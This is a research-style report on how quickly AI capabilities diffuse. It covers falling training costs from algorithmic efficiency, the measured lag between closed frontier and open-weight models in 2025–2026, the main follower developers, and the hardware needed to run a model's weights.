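| MIRI, median | Least compute that reaches a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2 to 30,000 across levels |
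| MIRI, weighted average | The same | about 60 | as above |
| Tadepalli | Mostly compute for running models | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

In Epoch AI's review of this literature, the author guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The guess includes post-training, which most published estimates capture poorly because developers rarely disclose how much compute it takes.

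### Why cheap followers improve faster than the frontier

The low and high estimates partly measure different things. Studies of frontier methods estimate how much more a leading developer gets from its compute than it would have with last year's methods. Nobody runs last year's methods on this year's clusters, so researchers have to infer the difference from scaling curves. Studies of catch-up compare the first model to reach a score with the cheapest later model to reach it, which researchers can do directly because both models exist.

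Followers can copy published methods, distill stronger models, or build a small model that is good at the tested skills and less good at everything else. Catch-up is the right measure for T(t) because an actor who wants a withheld capability doesn't care whether its method would also advance the frontier.

Catch-up can be fast, as MIRI's sanity check shows. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to about a 40-fold saving in compute per year.

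However, catch-up measurements also depend on how efficient the first model was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same index level as Grok 3 about a week later, with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. In both cases, xAI had used more compute than the capability required, so the savings don't measure the rate of efficiency progress. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a gain of more than 200 million times a year.

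Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected to MIRI's estimate. He suspected that the result was largely due to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and suggested estimating catch-up separately for wasteful and efficient models. Without those two models the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, and Shah accepted that his first claim had been wrong. He still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly train for the tests and because reasoning models do some of their computing when they answer instead of during training.

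The remaining disagreement is small. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, MIRI and Shah forecast how much less compute it would take in September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. MIRI's central forecast was a factor of 20, and Shah's was about 13. Shah also agreed that a factor of three per year is too low for catch-up progress.

### From $500 million to $1 million

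Suppose a capability first costs $500 million to train, about as much as Grok 4's final run. The table shows how long the cost takes to fall to $1 million. The columns with experiments assume the actor must spend ten times the cost of the final run, roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024, so the total has to fall from $5 billion. The last two columns add the gain of 1.4 times a year from cheaper chips, because most of the estimates above measure operations, not dollars.

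| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Final run only | With experiments | Final run, cheaper chips | With experiments, cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 7.8 years | 4.3 years | 5.9 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |

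The results in the table depend most on the choice of g. A tenfold increase in the starting cost adds about two years at the slowest rate and only seven months at the fastest. Errors in T(0), such as those from uncertainty over Grok 4's utilisation, therefore matter much less than they seem to. A developer who keeps a capability expensive through secrecy about its experiments gains only a modest amount of time.

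Staff pay lengthens the wait because it leaves less money for chips. Three engineers at $165,000 each would take about half of a $1 million budget. Halving the chip budget adds about seven months if compute needs fall threefold a year, and about two months if they fall 60-fold a year.

The 60-fold rate is the least believable, because it would have to hold for a year and a half, even after efficient developers had removed whatever waste was in the first run. The threefold rate is probably too slow for catch-up, since it leaves out distillation and post-training. Two to six years is a reasonable range for the price to fall from $500 million to $1 million, and two to four is more likely if good teacher models or open base models are available.

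### The measured price of GPT-2

There is little data on how the price of a fixed capability changes over time, because people rarely retrain obsolete models. GPT-2 is an exception, thanks largely to Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla who publishes code for training small language models.

| Date | Hardware and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours | about $43,000 |
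| 2024 | 8 H100s for 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | 8 H100s for about 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100s for 3.04 hours | about $73 |

The first figure is Karpathy's reconstruction, not an OpenAI disclosure. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, he multiplied 32 chips by 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, taking the hardware details from a Reddit thread and a model description. The result, about $43,000, is close to the $50,000 that Howard and the Brown students estimated in 2019. The second figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, and the third from Willison's *nanochat* (2025).

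The final figure is for a model that slightly beats GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the price fell 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3, which accounts for some of this drop. The rest came from using about 220 times fewer chip-hours, partly because the chips are faster and partly because the methods are better.

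From 2019 to 2024, the price fell a little over twofold a year. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it fell fourfold in less than four months, after Karpathy and others started competing to cut the training time. How quickly an old capability gets cheaper therefore depends on whether anyone is working on it. People have an obvious reason to do that work when the capability is commercially valuable or useful for crime.

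Two other dollar prices in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* fell at similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 would have cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which is a factor of 3.2 a year. All three rates are slower than the higher estimates in the literature, even though they include the effect of cheaper chips.

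None of these cases represents today's frontier well. Karpathy's three-hour run takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation, some 14 million times less than the estimate for Grok 4. One person can test two ideas in a day for $73 each, and everyone involved shares code and data. But each full-scale attempt at a frontier capability costs millions of dollars, and much of the method is secret. GPT-2 also had no post-training, which is where distillation saves the most. Secrecy and the cost of each attempt would probably make prices fall more slowly for frontier models, while distillation and commercial interest would probably make them fall faster, so the GPT-2 rate can't simply be applied to them.

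### How the leader can stay ahead

The fall in T(t) is the access effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe. It comes from the same equation as their performance effect, the improvement that a fixed budget buys over time:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. When either function improves, both effects follow.

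Efficiency gains needn't erase the leader's advantage. Suppose a leader spends $500 million on a run, a follower spends $5 million, and g is three for both. The follower reaches the leader's original capability after 4.2 years. If the leader has kept its budget constant, its newest model will then use 100 times as much compute as the follower's, as at the start. If the leader has doubled its spending every year, which is about how fast the cost of the most expensive known run has grown since GPT-4, the ratio will be about 1,800.

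Developers have so far spent more as efficiency has improved. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. When a method makes large training runs more productive, developers have a reason to do even larger ones, as long as customers will pay for the better models. If language models stopped becoming more useful with scale, the same improvements would mostly cut costs.

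Some improvements have more of one effect than the other. Distillation mainly has an access effect, because it produces a cheaper copy of an existing model. DeepSeek-V3's design changes should also work in larger training runs, so they also help leaders that adopt them. Leaders may also keep their own discoveries private, so g can be higher for them than for everyone else.

The leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and improvements since then have had little practical use. But in direct competition, such as trading or litigation, a small advantage can still win most of the reward.

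### The argument that capabilities converge

In their working paper *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT suggest that most of AI may be heading towards such a ceiling (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026). They compare a leading model, whose training budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6 times a year, with a "meek" model whose budget stays at $1,000. Both learn from the same kind of data and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

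The result follows from how training loss responds to compute. Part of the loss is irreducible because text cannot be predicted perfectly, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces the rest by less than the one before. The leader's improvements therefore become very small while the meek model's are still larger.

Suppose the meek model and the leader both start with a reducible loss of 1, and each tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) cuts that loss by 29%. The researchers assume that hardware doubles in value every two years and algorithms every eight months, so the meek model's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. The gap between their losses is 0.14 after one year, peaks at 0.24 after about three and a half years, and falls to 0.11 after ten years, although the leader is then spending about 370,000 times as much.

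If this is right, withholding weights eventually achieves little even where relative position matters, because anyone can train a model almost as good as the leader's. But the argument depends on loss being a fair measure of usefulness, and a small difference in loss could make a large difference in practice. An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, but doubling that chance to 0.2% lowers the completion rate to 14%.

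The researchers also test this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, where scores first diverge and then converge. They acknowledge that this convergence may reflect the exam's maximum score more than general ability. They are unsure whether their model holds for systems trained on synthetic or adaptively chosen data, and they accept that competitors in adversarial games could keep diverging. These cases go beyond predicting human text, as does reinforcement learning, on which frontier developers now spend heavily. Convergence is therefore plausible for simple tasks with a clear ceiling, but much less certain for long agentic work.

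For a fixed capability, the cost reply doesn't depend on this dispute, because T(t) falls whether or not the leader's advantage lasts. The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms matters more, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson have themselves helped to undermine it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues measured. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the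 separate savings gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

The gains from two changes depended on scale. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other was a correction to the balance between model size and training data, which matters little in small runs and more in large ones. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the researchers' results account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. These two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

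The remaining improvements raised efficiency by a factor of about 2.6 over 11 years, or 9% a year. If an actor with little money could rely only on these and on cheaper chips, the price of a $500 million capability would take nearly 15 years to fall to $1 million. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with more compute more than those with less.

The historical rate of three times a year could also be too high for the pretraining of recent models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so a study that compares each year's largest models with LSTMs finds progress every year, even when nobody invents anything. An actor trying to replicate a model from 2026 can't save money by switching to transformers, because the original developer already used one.

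This argument doesn't explain the catch-up data. The language models that MIRI compared came from 2023 to 2025, when transformers were already standard, and the compute needed for a given score still fell quickly. The most likely reasons are better data, distillation and post-training, which the MIT experiments hardly cover. The experiments also used small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study is good evidence that gains can depend on scale, but weak evidence for the 9% figure.

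Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reviewed published results in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* and reached a similar conclusion. They credit the transformer with reducing the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixtures of experts with reducing it by a factor of 7 to 11, and classify both gains as dependent on scale. Changes that help at any scale, such as a better way of encoding word order, each reduced compute by less than a factor of two.

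They then tested some of the changes on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Compute saving, smaller model | Compute saving, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Three changes expected to help at any scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient. The first two changes, which reduce the memory or computing needed to relate words to each other, did less harm in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But neither helped at either size, so the large savings come from the published results and not from this experiment. The saving from the other three changes nearly halved as the model roughly doubled in size. This is some evidence against the claim that they work equally well at any scale, but two small models are too few to settle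 the matter.

Josephson (2025), who worked on the study, infers in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that access to large-scale compute gives researchers a considerable advantage, because some of the best methods look useless in small tests. He also reports researcher Tom Davidson's objection that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Either way, the advantage applies to discovering methods. A follower can copy a published method without repeating the tests that proved it, as long as its own training run is large enough to benefit.

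DeepSeek-V3 suggests how large efficiency gains can be. It performed at least as well as Llama 3.1 405B, whose final training run took 11 times as many GPU-hours on slightly better chips. Josephson thinks DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, yet DeepSeek's run cost less than $6 million.

At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, an actor with $2 million can buy about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly half of what DeepSeek used and well above the 10²³ FLOP beyond which Sanderson and colleagues expect mixtures of experts to help most. An actor with $50,000 can buy only about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. If future gains also depend on scale, T(t) could fall from hundreds of millions of dollars to a few million quite quickly and then much more slowly, so a student group would wait far longer than a small company.

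## How far followers trail the frontier, and who they are

An actor who can't afford T(t) can still get a capability if a richer developer reaches it and publishes the weights. The actor's wait depends on the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in a follower's model.

### Measuring lag

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by how much earlier a closed model first scored at least as high. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier.

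After an open model is released, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By 3 December it was 93 days. If followers released a model every four months, each two months behind at release, the best open model would be four months behind on average. Lags measured at release are therefore shorter than lags averaged over time, even for the same models.

The gap in score between a follower and the frontier can change while the lag in time stays the same. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to nearly 8 points, but Kimi K2.6 was still five months behind.

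These scores have wide margins of error. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, below GPT-5's August 2025 score, to 159.3, about level with GPT-5.5 Pro. Some of the error probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but the estimated lag for a single model still isn't accurate to the month.

Gaps in percentage points are harder to interpret than gaps in months, because they shrink when both models approach 100% and don't show how long an actor would have to wait for a given capability. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla put the lead of closed models over open models at 8.04 points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024, almost nothing in February 2025 and 3.3 in its July 2026 report.

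### Measurements since late 2025

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and found it about eight months behind the best American models. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

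Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' computer-security skills in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The tests included 70 short tasks and simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a model almost seven months old on the simulated attacks. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

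Other researchers time how long open models take to pass particular scores. *How far behind are open models?* divides 17 tests into levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and records when the first closed and the first open model reached each level. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) instead picked the closed models that began a new phase, such as agents, and timed how long open developers took to match them. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports an estimate that Mozilla made from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

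| Source and date | Index or tests | What the figure compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open and closed models, average from 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 17 tests | First open and closed models to reach each level | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
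| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | Leading open models and earlier closed ones | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agentic tests | Time taken to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | METR's task lengths | Trends fitted to open and closed models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber version of Epoch's index | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | 6–7 months |
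| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo when their weights came out | 64 and 175 days |

All these lags are shorter than a year. Much of the spread comes from which tests are used and whether the lag is measured at release or as an average.

### Reasons the lag may be longer

Closed developers often have a capability well before they release it. Raschka warns that they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume, Anthropic waited 114 days before releasing Fable. Followers also test models before release, so one can't simply add these delays to the lag. But defenders have more time to prepare than the release dates suggest when a developer gives them early access.

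Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the results DeepSeek selected, compared with eight months in CAISI's evaluation. It scored 96–97% on three mathematics contests, about as well as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI fixed its list of tests beforehand, so it didn't choose them to produce this result. The agency belongs to a government that competes with China, but the independent comparison of 17 tests found a similar difference between public and private tests.

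Followers do worst on unfamiliar work. WeirdML is a private test of unusual machine-learning problems. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on this test and had still not matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 11 months.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did well on general tests but much less well at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20. It still completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so it was capable of real harm.

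### Evidence for a shorter lag

Kimi K3 also provides the best evidence that the lag is shrinking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of website coding. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months. Kimi K3 also outscored Fable 5 in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

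Some measurements may overstate the lag. People who run private tests often access Chinese models through third-party hosts to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could raise its models' scores. AISI didn't try to find the best settings for open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

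Cloutier and colleagues find that catching up takes about half as long in each new phase of AI. Followers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 to 6 months to match the models that began the agentic phase. This trend covers only three phases, and the choice of starting model for each is a matter of judgement. The comparison of 17 tests found instead that the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. Extrapolations are unreliable. Doubleword's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

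A fair estimate for late 2026 is two to five months on widely used tests and six to ten on private tests and hacking.

### Who the followers are

Epoch's May 2026 table shows roughly how many developers were within a year of the frontier. At least eight had released a model that scored above 147.3, the score of OpenAI's o3, which was one of the leading models a year earlier. They were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, though xAI beat o3 by a very small margin. CAISI's estimate adds DeepSeek, and Amazon joined the group in December with Ergo. MiniMax and Xiaomi are probably close enough to count as well, which makes about a dozen companies in two countries.

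Counts with looser standards are not much higher. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) profiled 13 significant open-weight developers, including France's Mistral, and rated the best Chinese models above all the American and French ones. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* counts six major laboratories in three countries.

The table below describes six followers. The costs are for the final run at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation.

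| Developer | Country | Source of money | Compute for one recent model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | Investors | Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $8 million | 64 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | China | Stock market, $105 million revenue in 2025 | GLM-4.7: 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $6 million | 6 months, GLM-5.2 |
| DeepSeek | China | Parent company and investors | DeepSeek-V3.2: 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $6 million | 8 months, V4 Pro |
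| Alibaba | China | Online shopping and cloud services | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (speculative), $21 million | Up to 8 months, Qwen 3.6 Max |
| Amazon | United States | Online shopping and cloud services | Not published | 175 days, Ergo |
| Meta | United States | Advertising | Not published | 2 months, Muse Spark (closed) |

The compute estimates come from Epoch, as do the scores behind the lags for Alibaba and Meta. The companies behind the $6 million to $8 million runs are rich, so following may take more money than those figures suggest. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its January listing to $65 billion in July. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was less than half of what it spent on R&D compute in the year to June 2025, so it depended on investors. Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?*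 (2026) puts DeepSeek's latest funding round at more than $7 billion and Moonshot's at about $2 billion, though both figures are second-hand. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026) reports that a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion also supports such companies.

Arcee, an American start-up with about 30 employees, has tried to follow on much less. According to Mint, it had raised only $50 million in total when it trained its open-weight model Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days, with a budget of roughly $20 million. If the whole budget had gone on the run's 1.6 million chip-hours, each would have cost about $12, so the money probably also paid for experiments, data and staff.

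Arcee's Trinity Large is much smaller than the leading models and trails them on many tests. It shows that a small skilled team with $20 million can build a useful general model, but not one near the frontier. Arcee also struggled to raise more money, partly because investors in OpenAI and Anthropic didn't want to fund a competitor. Reflection AI raised more than $2 billion, but had not yet released an open model by August 2026.

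### How many developers reach each level of compute

In Epoch's May 2026 table, at least seven developers have models with estimated compute above 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about $6 million). At least four of them have passed 10²⁵ FLOP (about $14 million), and xAI has passed 10²⁶ (about $140 million). The counts could be higher, because Epoch has no estimates for many closed models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. The projection counts models rather than developers, but if each developer trained one or two such models a year, 30 models in two years would come from roughly 8 to 15 developers.

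Epoch expects 235 models to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but it expects only 11 models released that year to be near the frontier, meaning that they use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Its estimates of that second number range from 3 in the low scenario to 56 in the high one.

### How laboratories with less compute keep up

Leading American companies have roughly ten times as much compute as many of their followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways a follower could make up for this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Each helps a follower catch up only if it benefits the follower more than the leader.

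Epoch doubts that followers innovate faster than leaders. A shortage of chips pushes followers to find efficiencies, and DeepSeek has found several, but testing ideas takes compute. Leaders also pay better, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed most of the largest advances, including reasoning models.

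Followers can copy quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their weights. Epoch argues that MiniMax and Z.ai still have to pay for experiments despite copying, though the companies' spending ratios are weak evidence for this.

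Epoch considers distillation the most convincing explanation and guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. The savings are larger for narrow skills and smaller for small student models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a graduate-level science test, while its student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and its student with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

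A simple calculation helps to test these explanations. Let r be the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and G the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute. If both use equally good methods and r stays constant, then

lag = ln r ÷ ln G years.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve three- to sixfold, G is between 15 and 30. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be only 8 to 10 months behind, even without any special advantage.

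An average lag of four months implies that the follower gets three to four times as much from each FLOP as the leader, which fits Epoch's guess about distillation. A lag of eight months, as in CAISI's evaluation, implies an advantage of at most 1.6 times. Much of the followers' extra efficiency may therefore be limited to the skills that public tests measure. The calculation is rough because it uses Epoch's tenfold gap in total spending on compute, and the ratio for training runs may differ.

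The formula also implies that followers would be 12 to 15 months behind if the leaders' new data centres raised r from 10 to 30. In April 2026, Epoch thought export controls made the gap unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is evidence against that forecast, but the six-to-seven-month lag Epoch later measured for cyber skills is consistent with it.

### One publisher is enough

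A short lag shows that some firms can follow the frontier, but it doesn't show that many actors can. People who consider it futile to withhold model weights cite the short lag, while defenders of the practice cite how few followers there are. These facts are compatible. Whether withholding weights restricts everyone else depends on whether any of the followers publishes the weights of its own models.

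An actor with $1 million might wait two to six years before it could afford to train a capability that initially costs $500 million, but less than a year if followers keep publishing. Almost all of that reduction comes from decisions by a few companies.

Companies that release their models' weights can stop doing so. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but not of Muse Spark, and Alibaba withheld those of Qwen3-Max. Developers that still release weights are taking longer to do so after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to an analysis summarised by @IT. Open-weight models can therefore fall further behind the frontier even if frontier models become no harder to replicate.

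By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing models and Amazon had still released Ergo, open-weight models would have trailed the frontier by about three months more.

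## What a holder of weights needs to use them

To use a model's weights, an actor who has downloaded or stolen them also needs chips with enough memory, software that runs the model, and someone who can operate both. If these cost nearly as much as training, the weights would be of little use to anyone who couldn't already train a model, and withholding them would restrict hardly anyone.

### Fitting the model into memory

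The chips must hold the whole model while it runs, so the first requirement is

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory.

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits, and at 4 bits each weight takes half a byte. Most of the working memory is a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Each conversation needs its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

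A model with 1.1 trillion parameters needs 550 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It needs more in practice, because 4-bit formats also store scale factors for small blocks of weights, and developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at 16 bits. If these add 12%, as they do for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the total is about 616 GB. A server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB, which leaves about 24 GB for conversations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the cache for 8,000 tokens takes about 280 MB in Kimi K2.6, a model of nearly this size. The server could therefore hold at most about 85 conversations of that length, or five of 128,000 tokens each.

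Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. The published file is 1.56 TB, according to AMD (2026). A server with eight H200s has 1.13 TB of memory, or 141 GB per chip, so a holder of the weights would need two. With newer chips, one server is enough. AMD ran K3 on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 309 GB each. The weights took 205 GB per chip, and a conversation of a million tokens would add about 15 GB.

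K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but this doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different ones.

Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract. Karpathy's GPT-2 calculation of January 2026 used a price of $3 per H100-hour, at which the eight H100s cost $24 an hour. K3 would cost $48 an hour on either sixteen H200s at the same price per chip or eight newer chips at an assumed $6 each. A year of continuous use would cost about $210,000 for the smaller model, close to the $200,000 assumed for the hypothetical gang, and about $420,000 for K3. Even if rental prices doubled, a year of K3 would cost less than 0.2% of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's final training run.

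### How much quality 4-bit weights lose

Rounding weights changes a model's calculations slightly, and the errors can add up. In 2024 Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 tests on quantised versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format caused no measurable loss of accuracy, and 8-bit integers lowered it by 1–3%. Models with 4-bit weights did about as well as those with 8-bit integers. A 2025 study of reasoning models by Liu and colleagues found almost no loss with 4-bit weights, but a serious risk of lower accuracy with fewer bits.

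Quantisation has a practical limit of around 4 bits. At 2 bits, K3's weights would fit on one server of eight H200s, but the model would probably be noticeably worse. Moonshot already publishes K3 mostly at 4 bits, so whoever downloads it does not have to quantise it. Someone who obtained a closed model's weights at 16 bits would have to quantise them or rent about four times as much memory.

### What sets the speed and the price per token

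K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, at about two operations per active parameter. A model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters for each token would need 27 times as many. Total parameters determine how much memory an actor has to rent, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic each token takes.

As in reinforcement learning, reading the weights from memory for each new token usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Serving software therefore uses batching, advancing many conversations by one token at the same time so that it reads the weights once for all of them.

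Epoch AI calculates how batch size affects output for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack can read 576 TB per second, so reading 500 GB of weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Reading each conversation's cache adds about 0.0005 milliseconds. By these figures, a batch of 100 conversations produces about 109,000 tokens a second and a batch of 870 produces about 667,000. Beyond that size, arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and adding conversations slows each one without raising total output.

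These are ideal speeds. Many services also use a small model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Epoch estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when reading memory is the bottleneck. Epoch fitted its calculation to 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, a similar model, and estimates a rack's output at 400,000 tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

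Batching makes each token much cheaper for large services. If each of the 72 chips costs $6 an hour, a fully used rack produces a million output tokens for about 30 cents. One person who rents eight H100s for $24 an hour and gets 100 tokens a second pays $67 per million, over 200 times as much, mostly for capacity that goes unused.

Long inputs reduce the advantage. Epoch estimates that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. The estimate assumes that the model processes each input from scratch, whereas agents mostly reread text they have already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached text accounts for more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter. Reusing cached text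 reduces computation, but the cache still takes up memory.

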